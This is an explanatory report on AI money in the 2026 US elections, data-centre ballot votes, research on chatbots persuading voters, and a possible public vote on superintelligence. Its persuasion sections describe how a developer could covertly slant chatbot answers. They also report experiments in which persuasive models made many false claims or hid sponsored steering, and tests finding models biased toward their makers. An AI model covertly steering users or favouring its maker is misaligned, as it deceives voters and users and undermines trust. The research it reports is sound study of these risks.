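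The third initiative came from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and has since restructured as a for-profit company, after agreeing with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to place roughly a quarter of its assets in a nonprofit. Ramarao's measure would have created a state board that could reverse such conversions, including any since January 1, 2024. It would also have required the converting organisation's assets to keep serving the charitable purpose for which they were acquired.

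Her campaign published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people for money. The appeal was shrewd because Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with OpenAI, but it evidently did not raise enough. None of the five AI initiatives filed in California for 2026 went to a vote. Drafting a law to restrain AI developers costs an ordinary citizen almost nothing, but getting it on the ballot takes a very large volunteer organisation or a donor with several million dollars.

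### AI money in the congressional elections

In 2026 the AI industry spent far more on candidates than on ballot measures, and it funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have together given a further $25 million (Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation, and its funders include Anthropic and Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei.

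| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Won | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

NDTV Profit reported days after the election that Leading the Future had won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent. These percentages are a poor measure of each group's influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help, while Public First spent over three times as much per candidate and presumably chose harder contests. Democrats also won both houses of Congress, which would have helped some of Public First's candidates regardless of its spending. Two Public First candidates, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote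 major state AI laws.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in upper Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI, lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. But Leading the Future's victory also lost it support. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Uber's office staff, who received campaign T-shirts in 2020, are not known to have blocked any part of the Proposition 22 campaign. AI researchers are harder to replace than Uber's office staff, and some of them work at AI companies because they worry about AI.

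OpenAI's connection with Leading the Future is disputed. Lehane advised on setting it up. The head of Build American AI, a linked group that does not disclose its donors, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI says it has no control over the super PAC. The discrepancy might come from carelessly describing Brockman's personal gift as OpenAI money. In June, Build American AI admitted that a contractor had run anonymous accounts on X under false identities, a few days after OpenAI publicly criticised such tactics.

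Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants no new law therefore only needs to keep enough senators undecided or opposed, which gives it the same advantage in Congress that opponents of a ballot measure have among hesitant voters.

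Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok chatbot, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times the two networks' combined total. He has many other political interests, so not all of that money should be counted as spending on AI policy.

### The data-centre votes of November 3

The ballot measures closest to a direct vote on AI were local ones on data centres, the large buildings of computers where developers train and run their models. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 of these measures. After officials had counted all 41, The National Law Review (2026) reported that voters had favoured new limits or requirements in 40.

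Other totals differ mostly because of when people counted and what they included. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) also counted 41 measures but could confirm only 33 results against data centres, because it was written before the count was complete. Mother Jones gives "nearly 40" measures and NPR "more than 40". Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures over the whole year, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4 and favoured limits in 46. NDTV Profit's 43 cities may include some that voted earlier in 2026.

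The one exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. NPR's *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures* (Javaid, 2026) describes the town as approving data centres. More precisely, its voters rejected an extra layer of review for certain industrial projects, including data centres.

At least six places voted specifically to ban data centres, according to an article in The New Republic. Many measures were narrower, although the article's headline and the report in Mother Jones both give the impression that voters banned data centres everywhere. A common type of measure capped a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but excludes the enormous ones that AI developers want. Some measures imposed a 180-day pause, and others required public hearings or a local vote before approval. One of the strictest,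 in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

The results are also less national than 40 victories in nine states may suggest, since 21 of the measures passed in Ohio, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes. The votes took place where residents had cared enough to force one or officials had expected one. A statewide proposal in Ohio failed to qualify for the ballot. Still, the margins were large. Mother Jones reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures opposed data-centre development, and in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent voted for restrictions.

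The companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to one, according to the advocacy group Data Center Resistance. This is the group's own estimate, and Mother Jones repeats it without saying which committees or spending it covers. If it is roughly right, these votes resemble the 2016 vote in Austin, which Uber and Lyft lost despite having about 66 times as much money as their opponents.

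In most of these places, the side seeking limits needed a Yes vote, which should have been harder to win because voters default to No. Pollster Mark DiCamillo's explanation of Proposition 22 may apply here too. A limit on data centres changes the law but keeps the town as it is, so a cautious voter could reasonably choose Yes. Joliet residents would not lose access to ChatGPT if a developer had to build elsewhere, so the companies could not use the warning that had worked for Uber. Residents had their own warnings about electricity bills, water and noise.

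### What voters thought of AI

In NBC's exit poll, as reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Cato cites somewhat lower state figures, with 58 percent in Ohio, 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi agreeing that AI will hurt society. More than half in each state also called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

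When pollsters asked people to rank issues, AI came near the bottom. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue to their vote. Gallup found them tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption.

The two sets of answers are compatible because a voter can call five issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. Many people dislike AI, but few choose a member of Congress because of it. AI's low priority matters less in a vote on a ballot measure, where voters don't have to weigh it against other issues such as grocery prices. Someone who ranks AI tenth can still vote to limit a data centre, and tens of thousands of such people did. But people who have not thought much about an issue are often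 easier to persuade, and no developer ran a statewide campaign to change their minds in any of these votes.

### No known campaigning inside the chatbots

No AI developer is known to have campaigned on any of these measures or candidates inside its own product, the way Uber did with its pop-up. OpenAI used a campaign committee, a law firm and lobbyists, and the two networks paid for advertisements.

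The developers' restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with more at stake. Their one statewide initiative stalled before the campaign for votes began, and none of the measures voters decided threatened to take a chatbot away from its users. A message in ChatGPT about children and suicide would also have reminded people of the lawsuits. Uber had stronger reasons to use its app in 2020, when it faced a court order and a vote on its whole business model.

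A pop-up in ChatGPT would have been hard to keep secret, since Uber's riders soon shared screenshots of the ones they saw. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a slight slant in a chatbot's answers about a ballot measure, because users have separate conversations and may never compare them.

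## What experiments show about chatbots as a campaign channel

Uber's pop-up showed every rider the same few lines, whereas a chatbot can respond to each user's doubts. If a user objects that a measure would eliminate jobs, the chatbot can answer that objection and any that follow. It can also help one side without showing anything that looks like an advertisement, by including one argument and leaving out another.

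A developer could therefore campaign in three ways. It could show its users a banner or notification, as Uber did. It could offer a labelled conversation in which the chatbot openly argues for the company's side. Or it could secretly bias the chatbot's ordinary answers. Researchers have mostly studied conversations meant to persuade, and know much less about banners and secretly biased answers.

### A test on a real ballot measure

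*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which Lin and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025, includes an experiment on a Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelics. About 500 people discussed the measure with a chatbot, according to Scientific American. Smithsonian magazine reports that their opinions moved by an average of roughly 10 to 14 points on a 0-to-100 scale. According to PsyPost, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure, and support among proponents dropped considerably when it argued against.

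These are changes in a rating, and fewer people would have changed their vote than their rating. Someone whose support rises from 20 to 35 still votes No, while someone who goes from 45 to 60 switches. The number of switched votes therefore depends on how many people start near the middle. On ballot measures, many people can start there. For example, a quarter of likely voters were undecided about Proposition 22 in September 2020.

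Lin and colleagues also ran larger experiments on national elections. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported either the participant's preferred candidate or the opponent, and told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and factual, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* In the United States, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two towards Donald Trump. The shifts were around ten points in Canada, with about 1,500 participants, and Poland, with about 2,100. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

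The American result is probably smaller because voters already knew what they thought of Trump. Few people have long-held opinions on a ballot measure, so the psychedelics experiment is the better guide to a vote on a new law. But its sample was small, and it covered only one measure in one state.

### Facts, accurate and otherwise

The chatbots relied on factual claims, and their effect fell by more than half when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using evidence. Some of these claims were inaccurate, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025).

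*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, investigated this on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, British adults had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Opinions moved by 8.3 points when the model was told simply to be persuasive, and by 10.6 when it was told to give information.

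Models that made more factual claims tended to persuade more, but their claims were less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of claims inaccurate.

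The errors seem to be a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A developer could therefore run an effective campaign without intending to deceive anyone and still tell voters many false things.

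Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than people often fear. Giving the model personal information about a participant added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one. In the British experiments, however, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text. The British study was large enough to detect a difference of three points, so its result on conversation deserves more weight. Even so, the text achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. That is encouraging for a developer considering a banner, although survey participants read 200 words more patiently than someone who has opened ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet.

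### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

Campaigns already employ people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such people with AI in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The human experts included elite debaters and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

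| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then let the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write messages as short as a debater's, at a debater's speed. It made about 37 factual claims in a conversation without these limits, compared with 12 with them.

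The AI's advantage thus came mainly from how much information it could deliver, and a dozen-word push notification can't deliver that much. An open banner would work more like ordinary advertising unless it drew people into a conversation.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Persuasion this short-lived would still be useful in the last weeks of a campaign, when Uber delivered more than half of its non-cash contributions by value. California mails its ballots about a month before election day, which means many people could vote while most of the effect remained.

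Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the increase came from people who already supported the cause. Giving information, which is the best way to change opinions, was the least effective way to get signatures.

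A developer with sympathetic users might therefore gain more by getting them to vote, or to write to officials, than by trying to convert opponents. But the experiments do not show whether a chatbot can get someone to fill in and return a ballot, which takes more effort than signing an online petition.

### Voters who ask for advice, and answers that lean

Some voters now consult chatbots without any campaign asking them to. The New Republic (2026), drawing on a New York Times report from July, describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and asked which ones matched his values. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many people do this.

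These voters are in some ways ideal targets because they chose when to ask, want an answer, and think of the chatbot as an adviser. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has claimed that more than 90 percent of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. The New Republic traces the figure to Anthropic's research on its own users. The figure covers chatbot use in general, so people may be more careful with a ballot.

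A model can influence people without being instructed to. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which nearly 20 percent of Trump supporters reduced their support for him after talking with a model about the 2024 election.

The best test of deliberate, hidden chatbot bias is a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that put the sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent picked one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide the promotion, 40.7 percent did, and only about one person in seven noticed any bias.

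Concealment cut the chatbot's effect by about half, measured against the 20 percent expected by chance. Labels did little to protect people, since 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book after a warning and with "Sponsored" on the screen. But picking a free book matters much less than voting on a law, and no rival was telling participants to pick a different book.

Some chatbots already seem to lean towards the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comments in 25 different ways. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own company's controversies than of other companies'. Those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such pattern. xAI's models had the largest bias, 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete loyalty.

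Another test gave less consistent results. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports how models responded to a social media post about artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) when asked how likely language models were to reach it by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an estimate about 3 percent higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Tagging OpenAI did not change the estimates from OpenAI's models, and Google's Gemini gave a lower estimate when the post tagged Google.

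Neither test shows that a company intended the bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred whichever company matched the identity researchers had given them, so a chatbot may favour its maker merely because it can identify its maker. At xAI, however, someone edited the standing instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok, in 2025 to stop it from naming Elon Musk, the company's owner, as a leading spreader of misinformation.

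Outsiders discovered that edit, and tests like Finke and Casper's could also reveal a chatbot's bias on a ballot measure. But those tests needed thousands of answers to measure a bias that no single user would notice, and researchers would have to repeat them during the campaign on the version of the chatbot that voters were using.

### Outside a paid survey

All the main political experiments used recruited participants, most of them paid, who had agreed to a conversation. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In ordinary life, people who find politics boring can close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in all three of their studies and suspect that getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them.

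Other kinds of campaigning can also persuade people when they pay attention. According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot and a video of a human advocate both changed opinions on immigration, and both effects were still measurable five weeks later. AI's results should therefore be compared with those of good videos in similar conditions, not with those of typical television advertisements, which viewers may not be watching.

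Participants also heard only one side. In a real campaign, opponents would advertise, journalists would report on the chatbot, and some voters would ask a rival company's model. A developer's obvious interest in the result would also make its chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's corrections of economic misconceptions persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. This problem especially affects labelled campaigning, because users have no reason to suspect a hidden bias until someone exposes it.

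A field experiment would settle more than another survey. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, but no randomised study of the 2026 elections seems to have appeared.

### How many votes a chatbot might move

OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week worldwide in September 2026. The number of them who vote in the United States is hard to estimate. Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, but that figure is now old and leaves out other chatbots.

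If 17 million people vote on a measure, as in 2020, and 60 percent of them use a chatbot, that is 10.2 million voters. If a tenth of those voters discuss the measure with the chatbot, and 5 percent of those who do switch to the side it favours, that shifts 51,000 votes. All of these percentages are assumptions. The 5 percent is meant to be cautious compared with the experimental results, but nobody has measured it in a real election.

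| What happens | Voters reached | Share who switch | Votes that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of users discuss the measure | 1.02 million | 5% | 51,000 |
| Every user sees a message that works as well as a conversation | 10.2 million | 5% | 510,000 |
| Every user sees a weaker message | 10.2 million | 1% | 102,000 |
| A banner draws a quarter of users into a conversation | 2.55 million | 5% | 127,500 |

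Switching 51,000 votes would change the margin by 102,000, or 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close vote. Reversing the result on Proposition 22 would have taken about 1.47 million switched votes. A banner shown to every user would reach ten times as many people, and if it worked as well as a conversation, it could take a measure from 48 percent to 51. It is unlikely to work that well, but it would need to persuade only one user in 200 to match the 51,000 votes from conversations, and, like Uber's pop-up, it would cost the company almost nothing to show.

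A hidden tilt in a chatbot's answers would reach only the people who ask. If hiding the persuasion halved its effect, as in the book experiment, the tilt would change about 25,000 votes. That is a small gain for a company that would face a scandal if anyone found out, although the tilt could also influence people who ask about related subjects without mentioning the measure.

The estimates also assume that one company controls all chatbots. A developer with half the users would move half as many votes, and a competitor campaigning for the other side could cancel some of those. If the conversations took place a month before people voted and only a third of the effect lasted, the 51,000 would shrink to 17,000.

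### What the developers' rules forbid

OpenAI would not let anyone else run such a campaign on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids users from creating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if a person reviews the messages first. Users also may not automate emails, texts or push notifications, build a public campaign chatbot, or use the company's tools to decide which voter should get which message. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal memos, poll summaries and help drafting speeches that a person will give.

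OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the November election, also says that the company will not accept political advertising "this cycle".

It is unclear whether these rules bind OpenAI itself. The restrictions apply to "all users", and read literally they would stop OpenAI's staff from using ChatGPT to mass-produce campaign emails. But they are OpenAI's terms for other people's use of its products, and OpenAI enforces them. The advertising ban applies to advertisers and lasts for one election cycle. Neither document mentions OpenAI showing its own users a notice about a ballot measure, as Uber did in 2020.

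OpenAI has made a clearer promise not to slant answers covertly. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says the assistant must never steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Slanted answers about a ballot measure would plainly go against the spirit of this rule, though a developer might argue that its own campaign is not the assistant's agenda.

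Anthropic addresses the conflict of interest more directly. It states in Claude's Constitution, its counterpart to the Model Spec, that it does not want Claude "to privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". It also asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects, though only "by default". Finke and Casper consider Anthropic's wording on manipulation weaker than OpenAI's, and found no statements from Google about manipulation or conflicts of interest in Gemini. The written rules are a poor guide to behaviour, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models favoured their makers in Finke and Casper's test and Google's did not.

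The Model Spec and the Constitution govern what a model writes, so neither would prevent a company from placing a banner above the conversation. Each company can also rewrite its own document at any time. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" could count as deceiving consumers. According to The New Republic, lawyers doubt that much of the policy would survive in court. It would not cover banners and labelled conversations, because the company discloses those, and the First Amendment probably protects them.

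## How a vote on superintelligence would resemble the vote on Proposition 22 and how it would differ

The demand that the public consent before anyone builds superintelligence became prominent in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (full text in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, both signed it.

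Both conditions are hard to apply. According to Marketing AI Institute, AI policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the first, arguing that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe before building it. The second doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or who would decide whether it was strong enough.

### Consent with and without a vote

Buy-in does not require a popular vote, and most campaigners for a prohibition want legislatures to pass it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes a federal ban, with a new agency to enforce it and prison terms of up to 20 years. In September 2026, British member of Parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls it the world's first such bill.

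Others would consult a small sample of the public. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and governments. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of briefings, they would select the documents that govern how AI models behave, and developers would have to adopt one of these to win certain federal contracts. Campaign pop-ups would probably have little effect on people who had studied a subject for that long. But Frazier's council would not decide whether anyone may build superintelligence.

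Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticises developers for consulting people on how to adjust the technology but never on whether to build it. Anderson Cooper made a similar point when he interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, remarking that nobody had voted on this. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, argues against putting technology to a vote.

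Nobody seems to have formally proposed a state or national vote on superintelligence itself. The California initiative that Alexander Oldham withdrew in 2026 came close, but it would have left the decision to a commission. Bloomington, Indiana, came closer. Bloomington City Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), passed nine to none in June, called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence. On November 4 the council passed an ordinance banning superintelligence from the city. The draft ordinance allowed repeal only if 95 percent of eligible voters agreed.

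The council removed that requirement before passing the ordinance, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) describes the requirement as still in force, along with a demand that scientists be 99.9999 percent certain of safety. Indiana Public Media is more likely to be right because it reports the amendment itself. No electorate could realistically have met the threshold in the removed requirement. Even if everyone who voted on Proposition 22 had chosen Yes, they would have been only about 80 percent of the 21 million registered voters to whom California mailed ballots. After the council passed the ordinance, Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would veto it, questioning the city's authority and how it would find violations,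 according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026).

### Where the public could vote

The United States has no national referendum, and a binding one would probably require a constitutional amendment. About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot. Indiana law does not allow such initiatives, according to Ballotpedia's *Indiana 2026 ballot measures*. California is the obvious place to try one, since most of the largest AI companies are based there.

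California's voters could probably ban companies from developing or selling superintelligence in the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California initiative that banned the sale of pork from farms with cramped pens, even though nearly all the farms were outside the state. But Californians could not stop a company from training the same system in Texas.

Congress could also override state ballot measures on AI by statute. An executive order like the one President Trump signed in December 2025 can start lawsuits against state AI laws but cannot repeal them. Federal law reserves radiation safety to the federal government, so in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new nuclear plants only because the state had economic reasons for it. If Congress reserved AI safety in the same way, a state ban based on the danger of superintelligence might be void.

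Trump would probably support such a law. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Voters are less keen on overriding the states. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll in which 70 percent wanted states to keep some authority over AI and 16 percent would bar them from regulating it.

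Switzerland allows national initiatives, which can amend the constitution if they gather 100,000 signatures and then win a majority of both voters and cantons. A Swiss ban on superintelligence would bind people in Switzerland and hardly affect the main developers, but the vote would show how a whole country votes on the question. Klaus and colleagues write that very few direct votes, if any, have dealt with technologies as powerful as electricity or nuclear energy. This claim is too strong for nuclear energy, because Austria, Sweden, Italy, Switzerland and several American states have voted on it.

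### A vote to permit and a vote to prohibit

No American law now forbids building superintelligence, so a vote to permit it would make sense only where a ban had already passed. The ban might specify that only voters can lift it. Or a legislature might pass an ordinary ban, and developers might then write an initiative exempting themselves, as Uber and Lyft did after AB 5.

In either case the developers would need a Yes vote, and voters' tendency to vote No by default would work against them. Mark DiCamillo thought the app companies had avoided this problem in 2020 because a Yes vote kept a familiar service running. A Yes vote on superintelligence would allow something nobody has experienced, so people who dislike changing the law and people who dislike changes to their own lives would both have reason to vote No.

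Votes on nuclear power suggest that permission is hard to win. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to open a completed nuclear plant, and 50.5 percent voted No. The plant never operated. In 1980 Oregon's voters approved a law that bans building nuclear plants there until the federal government has a permanent site for the waste and the state's voters agree. No company seems to have sought their approval since.

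In a vote to prohibit superintelligence, developers would only need to defeat the measure, which they could do by persuading people that it was confusing, too broad or premature. In June 1976 Californians rejected, by about two to one, an initiative that would have restricted nuclear plants unless the legislature was satisfied that they were safe, a condition much like the first one in the Statement. Six other states rejected similar measures that November. In 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering, after scientists and drug companies had warned that the limits would harm medical research.

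In 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants and, on the same day, rejected a permanent phase-out. A ten-year ban on superintelligence might therefore do better than a permanent one. However, the two Swiss measures differed in more than duration, because the phase-out would also have closed existing plants.

The developers could also put a milder measure on the ballot beside the ban, as OpenAI did when it answered Common Sense Media's child-safety initiative with its own. A measure that required audits and safety tests, with a clause voiding its rival if the rival won fewer votes, would give worried voters an alternative to the ban. It would suit public opinion well, since a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority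 Report* (2026).

Voters' default to No does not always help companies. In November 2026, voters approved nearly every local limit on data centres, probably because a limit kept their town as it was, and they might see a ban on superintelligence in the same way. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, warns against treating those votes as a verdict on AI research, since people were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The votes are still evidence that voters could approve restrictions on AI companies.

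### What the polls asked

Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked the poll question closest to a vote on whether to allow superintelligence. In late September 2026 it surveyed 1,000 registered voters about AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building such AI and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

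The best guide to a vote on prohibiting superintelligence is a poll that Data for Progress, a progressive firm, conducted in the same month. The firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported the proposal, including 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it. But the question combined two policies, so the 68 percent includes people who wanted the pause and only tolerated the ban.

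The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults a few weeks before it published the Statement. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. People holding these two views could vote differently on a measure to permit superintelligence under strict conditions. The pollster's report, the institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), adds that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and that a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway. Opponents of a ban could use that expectation to argue that a ban would only hand the technology to someone else.

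Several of these polls come from groups that favour regulation, and none measures what people would think after months of advertising. Still, a ban would start much further ahead than Proposition 22, which began at 39 percent to 36 in the Berkeley poll. To defeat a ban that started at 68 to 25, developers would need to win over every undecided voter plus another 18 percent of all voters. If 17 million people voted, as in 2020, that 18 percent would be about 3.1 million people, roughly twice the number who would have had to switch sides to reverse the result on Proposition 22.

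Such leads can disappear. Californians were open to legal sports betting in February 2022, but that November they rejected the companies' measure by about five to one. Opinion could also move towards a ban. Political analysts at The Argument think the dangers of AI remain theoretical for most voters and that a crisis could change this quickly.

### The two campaigns compared

The table compares Uber and Lyft's position in 2020 with a developer's position in each kind of vote.

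| Factor | Proposition 22 | Vote to permit superintelligence | Vote to prohibit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote the companies need | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opinion at the start | 39% for, 36% against | 58% against building it | 68% for a ban with a pause |
| Voters the product reaches | At most 14% for Uber | Unknown, perhaps most | Unknown, perhaps most |
| Service that users could lose | Rides and deliveries | None they have now | Present chatbots, if the text is broad |
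| Workers as messengers | Drivers, mostly in favour | Researchers, divided | Researchers, divided |
| Opponents' money | $18.9 million | Probably more | Probably more |
| Undoing the result | Seven-eighths of each house | Perhaps impossible | A later vote or law |

Developers would have better access to voters than Uber had, but their message would be less relevant to what users were doing when they saw it. Uber's riders read about losing the service while they were ordering a car, whereas someone using ChatGPT to correct an essay has no reason to be thinking about superintelligence. If OpenAI showed a banner warning that a ban would take ChatGPT away, users could also ask ChatGPT on the same screen whether that was true. OpenAI would then have to either let ChatGPT contradict the campaign or slant its answers, and slanting them would violate OpenAI's published rules.

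AI could also help with work that companies used to pay consultants for. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman imagines a campaign in which AI writes the initiative, finds sympathetic voters and directs the volunteers who collect signatures. This would help citizens who want a ban at least as much as it would help the companies, which can afford to hire people for this work.

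A lack of money would hardly limit the developers. Anthropic alone was worth $183 billion in November 2025, and Elon Musk spent more than twice the budget of Proposition 22 on the 2026 elections. Supporters of a ban would probably have more money than the unions had in 2020, since Public First has shown that donors will pay tens of millions of dollars for stricter AI rules. But Anthropic is one of those donors, and it might not fund a ban on what it is trying to build.

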